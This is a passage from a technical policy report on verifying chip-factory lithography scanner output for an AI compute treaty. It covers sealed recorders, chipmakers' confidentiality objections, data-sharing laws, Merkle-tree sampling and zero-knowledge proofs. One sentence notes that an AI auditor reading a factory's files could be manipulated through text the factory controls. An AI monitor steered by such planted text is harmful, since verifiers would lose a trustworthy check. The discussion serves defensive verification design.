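A factory could also misuse the circuit that destroys the key. The EDAS version reacts to temperatures above 95°C, so the factory could heat the box and blame an accident. The older signed records would remain valid, but the box could not sign new ones. A treaty should require a prompt inspection when this happens, as it should for a lost connection.

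Controlling the software matters as much as controlling the keys, because altered software could make a genuine chip sign anything. The IAEA's rule that it installs all updates itself would be very awkward for a scanner's controller, because vendors update scanner software to fix faults and improve performance, and inspectors would have to review each new version. A separate box with a small program that rarely changes would avoid most of this work. Both sides could examine and sign any update before the box would accept it.

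Thomas (2016) suggests in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* that the boxes could also monitor the ports through which engineers change the software or settings of inspectors' equipment. A box on a scanner's service port could give a verifier a dated record of software changes. The record would not show whether a change was meant to deceive, but inspectors would know when to look more closely.

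Tolk and colleagues point out that inspectors could save a visit by installing updates remotely over an encrypted connection. That would require a network path into the factory, which a chipmaker using a one-way link wants to avoid. For scanners, installing updates during inspections would probably be better.

### A foreign device inside the factory

A state may distrust a foreign recorder in its most advanced factory for the same reasons chipmakers distrust the vendor's link. Encryption adds to the suspicion, because the state can't tell what the messages contain.

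The IAEA encrypts data partly to keep it from the operator, and treats anything that leaves a sealed enclosure unencrypted as shared. A copy of the factory's own messages doesn't need that secrecy, because the factory already has them. The box could sign the messages without encrypting them, so the factory could read everything before it left and add its own encryption against outsiders. One drawback is that the factory would learn immediately when the box had failed, and could use the opportunity to cheat.

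The factory shouldn't see readings from the verifier's own sensors before it makes its declaration. The recorder could store the readings under seal and release them to both sides afterwards, so the factory would eventually know what had left the building.

The state would also want to know what was inside the box. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose hardware for verifying AI agreements in data centres. The same approach would help here, since extra functions are harder to hide in a simple device. The verifier could deliver more boxes than it needed and let the state choose some at random to take apart. Inspectors would install the rest without giving the state unsupervised access to them. The state's engineers could also check the circuit to confirm that the box cannot send signals to the scanner.

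States might accept this, since Baker notes that in nuclear arms control they tolerated inspectors and equipment physically close to sensitive information. But the secrets in a chip factory are also commercial, and a company could lose its lead over competitors even if its government was satisfied. A recorder is at least easier to accept than a device that can switch a machine off.

### How mature the components are

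*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The survey deals mainly with AI chips and data centres, so its ratings apply to scanners only where the components are similar. The ratings are Ansari's own judgements from published work.

| Component | Ansari's rating | Consequence for scanner records |
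|---|---|---|
| Signed hash chain | Not rated | The software is well established and needs no new research |
| Attestation based on commercial secure chips | Near-term | Engineers would have to adapt it to the recorder |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires research and development | A treaty could not yet rely on the chip alone |
| Electricity monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | It could show that a supposedly idle scanner was working |
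| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Inspectors could check seals and replace recorders |

Commercial experience supports the caution about secure chips. Ansari describes repeated successful attacks on SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs inside an ordinary processor. Some extracted information through side effects of the processor's work, while others disturbed its operation to cause errors. A signing device should therefore have its own chip rather than share a processor with the scanner's other software. The chip should also be replaceable, because the scanner may still be in use when somebody breaks the chip's cryptographic method, and some secure hardware can't switch to a new one.

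Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break, as long as attacking it leaves evidence. A state's laboratories could open and probe individual chips, but doing this to thousands of AI chips would be implausibly expensive. That argument is much weaker for scanners, because a state might need to defeat the recorders on only a few dozen machines to hide a production line, and it could spend months on each one.

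Inspectors could regularly remove some recorders at random and take them apart in their own laboratory. If a state had altered 5 of the 40 recorders in a factory, a random sample of 8 would have about a 69 percent chance of including at least one altered recorder. The laboratory would still have to recognize the alteration. Replacing the 8 would cost little, at a few hundred dollars in parts for each, so the limit would be how often the factory would let inspectors reach its machines.

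## What chipmakers would refuse to share, and why

Even a factory that accepted a verifier's recorder would want to limit what the recorder sent out. Its objections would depend on the data and who might eventually see it. A competitor could learn how the factory solves its production problems, a customer could use the data to demand lower prices, and a foreign government could look for weaknesses in the country's chip industry.

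### From on/off signals to full recipes

The table ranks six kinds of scanner data from least to most sensitive. The ranking is a judgement based on how much damage sharing each kind could do and how hard the data would be to obtain elsewhere.

| Data | What a competitor could learn | What a customer could learn | What a foreign government could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine on or off | Breakdowns and slow periods | Whether an order might be late | Whether sanctions or shortages have stopped production |
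| Total passes | How busy the factory is | Whether it has spare capacity | Roughly how much the factory can make |
| Passes by product | Which products are selling | How much capacity rival customers get | Output of AI or military chips |
| Reticle identifiers | When new designs start and old ones end | When rivals change their designs | Who orders which chips, if it also has the register |
| Overlay and dose corrections | Which layers cause trouble and how the factory corrects them | Whether quality differs between factories | How well the factory copes without the best machines |
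| Full recipes | Much of the lithography process | How one foundry's process compares with another's | Settings that could help its own chipmakers |

Companies already publish some of what the first two rows would reveal. TSMC reports how many wafers it ships each quarter and how much of its revenue comes from each node. SMIC reports its capacity and its utilization, the share of that capacity in use. But these figures cover a whole company over three months, while scanner records could show one factory's work day by day. If the records showed a factory's total falling by 30 percent, its customers would know it had idle machines and would probably ask for a discount.

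Pass counts for each product are more sensitive because they can reveal the yield, which the scanner doesn't record. Suppose the records show that a factory finished 10,000 wafers of a processor, with 64 dies on each, or 640,000 dies in all. If the customer's sales figures show that it received 384,000 working processors from those wafers, the yield was 60 percent. Unsold stock would make the estimate less exact, but it would still be useful to a competitor.

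Even if a reticle identifier is a random number, its pattern of use reveals information. For example, a new set of reticles shortly before a product launch might mean that the designer had found a fault. Anyone who also had the register linking reticles to products could follow each customer's orders. Identifiers rank higher than passes by product because a factory could report the passes under neutral labels.

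Overlay and dose corrections take months of experiments to develop. They compensate for effects such as the bending of wafers under layers of film, and they are specific to a factory's machines and materials, so a competitor couldn't simply load them into its own scanners. Full recipes would reveal more. For example, an expert could estimate the spacing of the finest lines from the illumination settings. A competitor with the full recipes would still lack the reticle patterns and the settings for etching and deposition.

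A verifier needs more sensitive data for harder checks. Checking a cap on output requires the number of passes for each product, and checking a ban on particular designs requires reticle identifiers and at least part of the recipes.

### The 2021 questionnaire

No government appears to have publicly asked chipmakers for scanner records, but the United States has twice asked for data that overlaps with the middle of the ranking.

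The earlier request came during the chip shortage of 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked chipmakers which nodes they could make, what they had sold in each of the past three years, how long orders took, how much stock they held and whether they had spare capacity. For the products with the largest backlogs, it also asked for the top three customers and their shares of sales. A notice from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) described responses as voluntary. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version.

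Spare capacity reveals much the same information as total passes, and sales by product reveal roughly what passes by product would. A reticle register would add customers' names. The questionnaire asked for nothing comparable to corrections or recipes, so it can't be used to test the bottom rows of the table.

The industry objected to disclosing the data and to what the government might do with it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), which represents nearly all American chip companies by revenue, told the department that contracts often required its members to protect customers' identities. It called production levels proprietary and warned that disclosing such information could be "extremely damaging". It also feared that officials would use the answers to decide who got scarce chips. An unnamed source told Reuters, as eeNews Analog reported, that if all the data leaked, clients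 could easily choose one chipmaker over another. Executives resisted, and so did lawmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021).

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called the heads of the major chipmakers and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel answers. Every major company then promised to comply, Bloomberg reported on the day of the deadline. But TSMC gave no customer-specific information in the three documents it filed (Caixin Global, 2021). Samsung told Bloomberg that its contracts prevented it from naming customers and that it had consulted the Commerce Department first. SK Hynix said the data it provided was consistent with keeping its clients' trust.

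Accounts differ on whether the companies disclosed production figures. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that early respondents had withheld production volumes and customer information, and that TSMC had left most of the form blank. ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* reported that Samsung, SK Hynix and a smaller Korean chipmaker, DB HiTek, had filed their key information confidentially. A company official told ETNews that, as far as the official knew, this included basic production information but no trade secrets. Both accounts may be right, because a company could leave the public form nearly blank and still answer some questions in the confidential one.

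ETNews also reported that the U.S. Department of Commerce had agreed to accept figures for each industry in place of customers' names. In its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), the department counted more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major producer, and praised their quality. It announced further talks with companies whose answers were incomplete, and it published only medians and other combined figures.

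The episode suggests that foundries, at least, would be more reluctant to share a reticle register than production totals, since some companies apparently gave production data in confidence but refused to name customers even under threat. It is weaker evidence that a verifier could get the production data it needs. The department was looking for bottlenecks and could use combined figures, but a verifier looking for hidden wafers needs figures for each factory.

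### Yield and the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion, mostly to subsidize chip factories in the United States. In 2023 the Commerce Department asked companies applying for the money to provide financial forecasts.

Korean newspapers reported in March 2023 that chipmakers seeking CHIPS Act money would have to give up closely guarded figures. KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023) listed wafer numbers, operating rates, yields, chip prices and the use of materials such as nitrogen and sulfur among the required data. Korea Daily's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* explained that yield is often confidential because it is a key indicator of a company's manufacturing ability.

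The official documents were less strict than these reports suggested. They came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that ran the programme. NIST's *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023) presents a spreadsheet for an optional first stage. Applicants who chose to use the spreadsheet were asked for monthly wafer capacity and price. Yield and utilization appear only as topics they could discuss in an accompanying explanation.

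NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) gives an example with separate capacity, price, utilization and yield figures for 5 nm, 7 nm and 9 nm wafers, though it says applicants don't have to follow the example. In June, NIST's *Financial Information for Full Application* (2023) encouraged companies to use their own internal models but warned that too little detail could delay a review. It also asked them to name their top customers where possible. The department therefore clearly preferred detailed yield figures but left room to negotiate.

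An executive at a Korean chipmaker told KED Global that some of the requirements were "hardly acceptable". At an industry meeting in Taiwan, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, called some conditions unacceptable (Fortune, 2023). He also said that TSMC was still talking to the department and hoped for adjustments (Taipei Times, *TSMC chairman urges government chip initiative*). Companies disliked having to share unexpectedly high profits with the government as well as data, so their complaints don't clearly show how much they would have resisted a request for data alone.

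All three companies eventually accepted subsidies. In late 2024 the department agreed to pay up to $6.6 billion to TSMC, $4.7 billion to Samsung and $458 million to SK Hynix, whose project was a packaging plant. Their applications are confidential, so it isn't publicly known whether they gave yields for each node, broader averages or something else, but evidently they gave enough to satisfy the department. A forecast for a factory that doesn't yet exist is much less revealing than measurements from one that is running, however, and a verifier would have no comparable subsidy to offer in return.

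Applicants' protection also had limits. NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information* explains that federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization can lose their jobs or go to prison, and that the CHIPS Act exempts applicants' data from public-records requests. It also says the programme office may share the data with other parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, as far as they need it for the programme. A Korean or Taiwanese applicant therefore had to accept that American intelligence officials might lawfully see its figures. It would find it much harder to accept a treaty body seeing them if the members included China.

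### Laws that restrict sharing

The governments of South Korea and Taiwan control the export of some manufacturing knowledge. South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act lets the government designate "national core technologies", which include processes for advanced memory and foundry chips. A company that developed such a technology with state funding needs approval to export it. Other companies must notify the government, which can stop the transfer. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking a core technology abroad to 6.5 billion won (several million dollars). Offenders also face at least three years in prison.

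A Korean case shows how widely officials may interpret "national core technology". Former Samsung workers who had fallen ill, and the families of others, wanted to see reports on chemical exposure in the company's chip factories. In April 2018 an expert committee at the industry ministry decided that the reports contained national core technology. It reasoned that somebody could infer the technology from details such as process names, production line layouts and monthly chemical use. By that standard, recipes and dose corrections would almost certainly qualify, and counts of passes for each product might too.

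Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish unauthorized acquisition of trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for foreign powers with 5 to 12 years in prison. The official list of these technologies, first published in December 2023, includes manufacturing processes at 14 nm and below. Because the offence concerns unauthorized acquisition, TSMC could presumably give records to a verifier with the government's permission. Without that permission, few employees would want to risk prosecution.

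China's Data Security Law could also prevent factories there from sharing pass counts. Its ban on giving data to foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies might not cover a treaty organization, which is arguably neither. But the law also creates a category of "important data", which companies can send abroad only after passing an official security assessment. Rules issued in March 2024 let companies assume that their data is not important unless the authorities have told them or publicly announced that it is. A factory could therefore start sending pass counts legally and have to stop if a ministry later classified them as important.

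The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives chipmakers a right to get their scanners' data from ASML, but it also limits sharing. ASML may use a chipmaker's machine data only under a contract with the chipmaker, and may not give the data to third parties except to fulfil that contract. A verifier therefore couldn't simply ask ASML for the records of Intel's factory in Ireland. If the logs contain ASML's trade secrets, ASML can insist on confidentiality measures before handing the logs over. It can refuse altogether in exceptional cases where it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed also allowing refusal when there is a high risk that the secrets would reach countries with weaker legal protection.

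These laws don't rule out a treaty, because each government could authorize the transfers when it ratified the agreement. But they mean a chipmaker can't safely cooperate on its own initiative, and they would give a reluctant government a legal excuse not to comply. The treaty should therefore list each permitted data field and require each state to change its laws before monitoring begins.

### What vendors may already see

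Chipmakers already let equipment vendors see some machine data, so they are less secretive than the disputes with Washington suggest. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, but it has published charts that required pass counts for individual EUV scanners. Either its customers don't regard these counts as proprietary, or they choose to supply them. In both cases, the data in the first two rows of the table already goes to an outside company that also serves their competitors.

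Customers keep considerable control over this access. The Taipei Times reports that ASML offers some of them joint service contracts, under which they do part of the routine maintenance themselves, and that TSMC is one of the clients that can get into their machines' systems this way. A company with that much bargaining power would probably want similar concessions from a verifier.

Many of the vendor's terms would suit a treaty. The verifier could agree to use the data for one purpose, name the people allowed to see it, log their access and share nothing with other bodies. But the factory operator's right to refuse a request would have to change. An operator can stop an ASML engineer from taking control of a scanner, and the worst result may be a slower repair. If it could refuse a verifier in the same way, it would do so whenever it had something to hide.

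Chipmakers also benefit from sharing data with ASML, which uses it to keep their scanners running and would lose important customers if it betrayed their trust. A verifier offers them no comparable service and might report them for a violation.

Legal remedies would be weaker too. A chipmaker can sue a vendor for breach of contract, but international organizations usually have immunity from lawsuits. States agreed to limited remedies in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants since 1997. Its annex on confidentiality lets the organization's head discipline staff who leak secrets and waive their immunity in serious cases, and it provides a commission to settle disputes. But it also exempts the organization from liability for leaks by its staff, so under similar rules a chipmaker whose most advanced process reached a competitor could not expect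 compensation from the organization. A scanner treaty might need a compensation fund, paid for by the member states, before companies would agree to share anything beyond total passes.

Contracts don't prevent every leak through equipment vendors. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2 nm process. One was a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, the Japanese equipment maker. Prosecutors said he had obtained the data from TSMC employees to help Tokyo Electron qualify its etching machines for 2 nm production. A verifier would have to hire people with industry experience to understand the records, and chipmakers could cite this case to object.

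### When the state objects and the company doesn't

Governments want to protect some information that companies share freely. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less secure, a problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff.

SMIC already tells investors its utilization every quarter, so it might see little commercial harm in reporting total passes. But records for each factory would show the American government which plants its export controls had slowed and which had found a way around them. Overlay data would be even more useful to the American government. It would show how well SMIC's DUV scanners performed at the limits of multi-patterning, and therefore which parts or services to restrict next. The Chinese government would have good reason to object even if SMIC's management did not.

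States that don't host the factory may also object. When TSMC answered the 2021 questionnaire, Chinese state media and social networks speculated about the threat to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance*. An industry analyst told the newspaper that the submissions posed little threat and looked like standard practice. But TSMC makes chips for companies in many countries, and any of their governments might worry about what TSMC's records would reveal. A treaty that covered a foundry would in practice need to satisfy its customers' governments too.

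Military production is probably the hardest case. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to expand chip production for defence and intelligence agencies. Intel might be willing to report the number of passes on those lines, but the Pentagon is unlikely to want China to know how many chips it was buying or when it began a new design. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and states could similarly move military chip production to separate buildings outside the monitoring system. Each exempt building would be an obvious place to make undeclared AI chips. The treaty would have to limit the number of scanners inside and let inspectors confirm the number, even if they never saw records of what the scanners printed.

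## Reporting usage without revealing trade secrets

A verifier can learn a good deal about a factory's output without taking away its records. The table lists five ways to do this, from simplest to most demanding. In a zero-knowledge proof, the factory proves mathematically that a statement about its records is true without showing them. In joint computation, several parties calculate a result from figures they keep secret from each other. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on scanner records, so the evidence on them comes mainly from nuclear inspections, cryptocurrency exchanges and supply chains.

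| Method | What the verifier learns | What else leaks | Whom or what the two sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed and rounded totals | Roughly how much the factory made | How busy it was; sometimes one customer's orders | The factory |
| Reading logs on site | Whether the logs fit the declaration | What inspectors remember, or can work out from repeated answers | The inspectors or their computer, and the logs |
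| Commitment and random audit | The contents of a few records, and how many others could be false | The product mix, estimated from the sample | The evidence used to check the opened records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a total is within its limit | Possibly the timing and size of the data | The devices and people that signed the records |
| Joint computation | A combined total, or whether two figures agree | What each party can work out from the result and its own figure | The parties' inputs, and that the computers' owners don't collude |

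### Delayed and rounded totals

A factory could wait a few months and then report, in round numbers, how many passes its scanners made and how many wafers of each class it finished. This costs almost nothing, but the verifier has to trust the factory's figures, and even the totals can reveal trade secrets.

Anyone who knows that the factory in the earlier example has 20 EUV scanners can estimate that it could make about 6.1 million passes a quarter. If it reports 4.9 million, it was running at about 80 percent of capacity.

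A customer's volume is easy to work out when the factory has few customers. Suppose a factory reports making 90,000 wafers of AI processors in a quarter for two companies. If one company bought 55,000, it knows its rival bought 35,000. Even if the factory rounds the total to the nearest 10,000, the company knows its rival bought between 30,000 and 40,000. Statistical offices often withhold a figure when one or two companies account for most of it, but a treaty that depends on the figures for AI processors can't allow this.

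Rounding also lets a factory hide some of its production. At the yield in the earlier example, 2,600 wafers hold about 100,000 working AI dies, and a total rounded to the nearest 10,000 wafers could easily omit them. A factory that rounded every month separately could leave out almost 5,000 wafers each time, or nearly 60,000 a year. Rounding the running total since the start of the year would be better, because it keeps the error below 5,000 wafers however many reports the factory makes.

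### Reading the logs on site

Inspectors could instead read the full logs inside the factory and leave with only a verdict, such as "consistent with the declaration". An inspector with industry experience might still remember the settings for a difficult layer.

Operators of uranium enrichment plants accepted a similar risk in the 1980s. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes an arrangement under which operators let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request, for a limited number of visits.

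A computer could read the logs in place of a person. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which sets out MIRI's 2026 design for verifying AI data centres, cites CIVET, a precedent from nuclear arms control. CIVET analyses radiation readings from a warhead, using software that both sides developed and simple hardware that both can inspect. The inspectors see only whether the warhead passed.

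Neither side can be sure the other hasn't tampered with the computer. Cankaya proposes using at least three sets of computers in a sealed area inside the monitored site. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All of them receive the same data, and no result leaves the area unless their outputs match. This should be easier in a chip factory than in a data centre, because checking a wafer's history takes far less computing than rerunning an AI model.

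Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a factory's exact output if inspectors can ask enough questions. They could ask whether output was above 500,000 wafers, then above 750,000 or 250,000 depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty answers would be enough to find any number below a million. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance. Cankaya adds that a rigged device could leak one bit of information with each deliberate fault, so the two sides would also need a limit on faults.

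Some checks need more judgement, such as deciding whether an unusual run of test wafers is plausible. Cankaya mentions an experimental AI auditor that reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A factory might be able to manipulate such an auditor through text in the files, because it controls many of the names in its logs.

### Committing to every wafer's record

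A factory that expected inspectors could prepare a false set of logs. It would have much less freedom to do so if it had already committed to its records by publishing a short fingerprint of them all. The usual way to calculate one is with a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The table shows a tree for four wafers, with invented four-character fingerprints.

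| Wafer | Record | Its fingerprint | The pair's fingerprint | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI processor, 20 EUV passes | a1f0 | 94b6 | c5a2 |
| 2 | Phone chip, 20 EUV passes | 7c3e | 94b6 | c5a2 |
| 3 | AI processor, 20 EUV passes | 52d9 | 1d77 | c5a2 |
| 4 | Test wafer, 3 EUV passes | e08b | 1d77 | c5a2 |

The factory publishes its totals and the root, c5a2. If the verifier asks for wafer 3, the factory provides that record and two fingerprints, e08b and 94b6. The verifier calculates the record's fingerprint, 52d9, combines it with e08b to get 1d77, and combines that with 94b6 to get c5a2. This matches the root, so the factory hasn't changed the record since publishing the root. The verifier learns nothing about the other three wafers except some fingerprints.

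The method works well at full scale. A tree for 1.2 million wafers has 21 levels, so opening one record takes 21 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes in total. The root is still 32 bytes.

Each record also needs a long random number. Otherwise the verifier could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible record and look for matches, and in the table wafers 1 and 3 would have the same fingerprint. Obici's *PoRv2* describes a system for cryptocurrency exchanges that adds random numbers to customers' records for this reason.

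The choice of records has to be random, and neither side should control it. A factory that could predict the choice would falsify the records that were not going to be checked, and a verifier that could choose freely might ask for all the records of one interesting customer. The two sides could each commit to a secret number, then reveal both numbers and use their sum to select the records.

### How many records to open

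Suppose F of the factory's W records are false and the verifier checks n records at random. The chance that any one of them is true is 1 − F/W, so the chance that all n are true is (1 − F/W)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − F/W)ⁿ

With 2,600 false records among 1.2 million, F/W is about 0.00217. For P to reach 95 percent, the chance of missing every false record has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

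n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00217) ≈ 2.996 / 0.00217 ≈ 1,380

The verifier therefore needs about 1,400 checks, or roughly one wafer in 870. Boyer and colleagues' formula for the IAEA's sample sizes, which assumes that inspectors never draw the same item twice, gives almost the same number.

| False records | Working AI dies they could hide | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
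| 260 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 13,800 |
| 2,600 | 100,000 | 320 | 1,380 |
| 26,000 | 1 million | 32 | 137 |

The 50 percent column is a realistic standard. Boyer and colleagues report that the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power stations, was a 50 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion within a year. Those odds might well deter a state that expected severe consequences.

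The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the factory, so finding a 1 percent fraud takes about as many checks in a huge factory as in a small one. Finding a fixed number of hidden chips takes more checks in a larger factory. In a factory ten times the size, 2,600 false records would make up a tenth as large a share, and the verifier would need about ten times as many checks.

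The formula also assumes that the verifier recognizes every false record it opens. If it recognized only half of them, it would need about 2,800 checks. If one record in a thousand contained an innocent error, the verifier would find one or two errors in 1,380 checks at an honest factory, and only about three more at the cheating factory. One mismatch should therefore lead to further checks, not an accusation. Cankaya says the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch until they can tell whether it is a technical fault or a violation.

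The sample also reveals the factory's product mix. If 30 percent of 1,400 opened records belonged to one customer, the verifier could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the customer accounted for about 28 to 32 percent of the factory's wafers. The records should therefore contain a product class but no customer name, or inspectors should open them only inside the factory.

### What to compare an opened record with

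A record that matches the root may still be false, so each opened record needs independent evidence to check it against. Without that evidence, the 1,400 checks prove only that the factory's records are consistent.

The best way to check a declaration is to compare it with the wafer itself. Inspectors could find the wafer by the serial number near its edge and look at its pattern under a microscope to see whether it matches the declared product. If they had to destroy every wafer they checked, the factory would lose a little over 0.1 percent of its output. The factory soon cuts up and ships its finished wafers, so it has to commit to its declarations, and the inspectors have to choose which wafers to check, before that happens.

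Nuclear inspectors handle this with a tamper-resistant computer known as a mailbox. The operator enters its declarations there each day, before learning whether inspectors will come, and agrees to keep the declared items on site for a fixed time. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial in 1993 at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel factory in the United States, where IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced eight times to check the daily declarations. The trial shows that a large company could work under the procedure, although Westinghouse was presumably not trying to hide anything.

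The holding time is the main burden for the operator. Boyer and colleagues calculate that an enrichment plant with 6 random inspections a year would have to hold its uranium cylinders for 32 days, and one with 18 inspections for 11 days. They think between 10 and 14 inspections would be acceptable to both sides. Chip factories have an advantage because a wafer stays in the building for about three months anyway. With 14 visits a year, most wafers would be present for at least three of them, and inspectors would need to check about 100 wafers each time. The factory would have to hold back only wafers that were nearly finished, since inspectors could learn little about the product from a wafer with few layers.

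The factory might try to move suspicious wafers once it knew inspectors had arrived. Boyer and colleagues propose video surveillance to detect attempts to remove undeclared cylinders after an inspection is announced but before the inspectors get access. In a chip factory, cameras could cover the automatic system that carries wafers between machines.

When the wafer is no longer available, the next best check is to compare the scanner's record with another machine's log, using a copy that the factory could not have edited after the verifier chose the record.

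To find wafers that have no record, inspectors have to choose wafers in the factory at random and ask for their records, because opening records can only reveal wafers that were recorded. If 2,600 unrecorded wafers were spread evenly through the year's production, then by the same arithmetic another 1,400 checks would be enough. The checks would not find any wafers made in a building the inspectors never entered.

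Cankaya's design for data centres also samples from records that the operator has committed to, but it provides better evidence with less effort. Devices on the network cables automatically calculate fingerprints of the data going into and out of the AI servers and send only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. When the verifier challenges a sample, the operator feeds the matching data into the sealed computers, which repeat the calculation and compare the results.

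A verifier can rerun a calculation years later if the operator has kept the data, but nobody can repeat the exposure of a particular wafer. Cankaya's fingerprints also come from the monitoring devices, whereas a factory would build its own Merkle tree unless it had sealed recorders. The factory's task is much smaller, though, with about 3,300 wafers a day in the example factory compared with 17 billion requests a day in Cankaya's example group of data centres. Cankaya presents the data-centre design as a working draft and asks experts to find its faults, so the draft doesn't show that the method would resist a determined state.

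### Proving a total without opening the records

A random audit can show that few records are false, but not that the records add up to the declared total. A factory could commit to 1.2 million true records and declare that they covered 300,000 AI wafers when the real number was 400,000. The verifier would probably notice a gap that large in its sample, but not a gap of 2,600.

One remedy is to store a sum alongside each fingerprint in the Merkle tree, so that the root contains the total. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency exchanges use such trees to prove how much they owe their customers. However, each opened record comes with the sums for the neighbouring branches, which reveal something about other customers. In a factory, the smallest branch would be a single wafer, and the larger ones might be a week's production.

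A zero-knowledge proof would let the factory prove a claim such as "these signed records sum to at most N passes of this class" without revealing anything to the verifier except that the claim is true.

One way to do this starts with a different kind of commitment, called a Pedersen commitment. For a wafer with v passes, the factory picks a random number r and publishes

C = gᵛ × hʳ

Here g and h are fixed public values in a special kind of arithmetic. The random number hides v, and nobody knows a practical way to open the same C with a different v. If the verifier multiplies the commitments for two wafers, the exponents add, so the product is a commitment to the sum of their passes. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for supply chains whose members may cheat, uses this property to combine quantities without opening the individual commitments.

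The verifier now has a commitment to the total but can't tell whether the total is below the limit. *ECO/CPO-DAG* points out that checking this requires an additional range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within certain bounds. Suppose three wafers had 40, 60 and 35 passes and the limit was 150. The total is 135, which leaves 15 to spare. The factory can write 15 as four binary digits, 1111, commit to each digit and prove that each is 0 or 1. Four binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 15, so the remainder can't be negative. If the total had been 160, the remainder would have been −10, and the factory could not have produced the proof.

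Each record also needs its own range proof, because otherwise the factory could add a fictitious wafer with minus 10,000 passes. Obici's system prevents the same trick by proving that no customer of the exchange has a negative net balance. It also keeps a separate total for each currency, as a factory would for each class of product.

### What has to be signed first

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't show whether the hidden records are true. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Kiesel and Heiss (2025) built a system that lets suppliers prove their products' carbon footprints without revealing how much material or energy they used. A certification agency has to inspect the calculation method in advance, and Kiesel and Heiss leave the authenticity of the data to future work. A chip factory could publish its method, which would be simple addition,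 but the authenticity of its data would be just as much of a problem.

For the claim about passes, a sealed recorder would have to sign each record, and whoever examined the reticles would have to sign the register that assigns each reticle to a class. The claim also has to cover every record between two agreed points in each recorder's log. Otherwise the factory could choose which records to include and prove a statement that is true only of those. Obici acknowledges that the zero-knowledge part of *PoRv2* can't show that the exchange included every customer.

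Exchanges deal with omissions by letting customers check that their own balances are in the tree. Companies that bought wafers could do the same, and most would have no reason to help a factory cheat. But Mohamed and Karame show that this fails when a customer cooperates with the exchange. An exchange that owes too much could record one customer's balance as zero, and the customer could agree not to check in return for being paid first. If the deal went wrong, the customer could still complain and pose as a victim. A secret AI project that ordered chips from a factory would be just as willing to skip the check.

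Mohamed and Karame's solution is to accept a changed balance only if the customer has signed it, so a customer who joins such a deal leaves evidence. In a chip factory, the customer's signature would be less useful than the recorder's, because the customer and the factory may both want to hide the wafer.

### How long the proofs take

Published running times suggest that proving the total for a year's wafers is practical. Obici reports that *PoRv2* produced a proof for 750,000 customers within 8 minutes on a laptop. At that rate, a proof covering 1.2 million wafers would take about 13 minutes, and one with a separate record for each of the 24.5 million EUV passes would take about four and a half hours. The 8-minute figure is the developer's own measurement, and *PoRv2* doesn't check a signature on every record.

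Other systems are slower. According to Mohamed and Karame, the one used by Binance, a large exchange, needs about a minute on a 32-core machine for 700 customers. At that rate, 1.2 million wafers would take about 29 hours. Mohamed and Karame's own system does check signatures, and it handled 369 updates a second in a test with about 65,000 customers. If it could keep up that speed for 1.2 million wafers, it would finish in under an hour. All these times would be acceptable for a monthly or annual declaration.

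The way a factory divides the proving work could affect the time it takes more than the number of records does. Kiesel and Heiss proved a carbon footprint with 30 production steps in about 7 seconds when they calculated everything at once, but took 212 seconds when they proved each step separately and linked the proofs in a chain. Producing a new proof after every exposure would therefore take a factory much longer, and a treaty doesn't need one that often. Checking is fast in either case. Kiesel and Heiss's slowest check took 0.73 seconds, and *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025) found that checking time stayed nearly constant as a database grew from 60,000 to 180,000 rows, while proving time grew in proportion.

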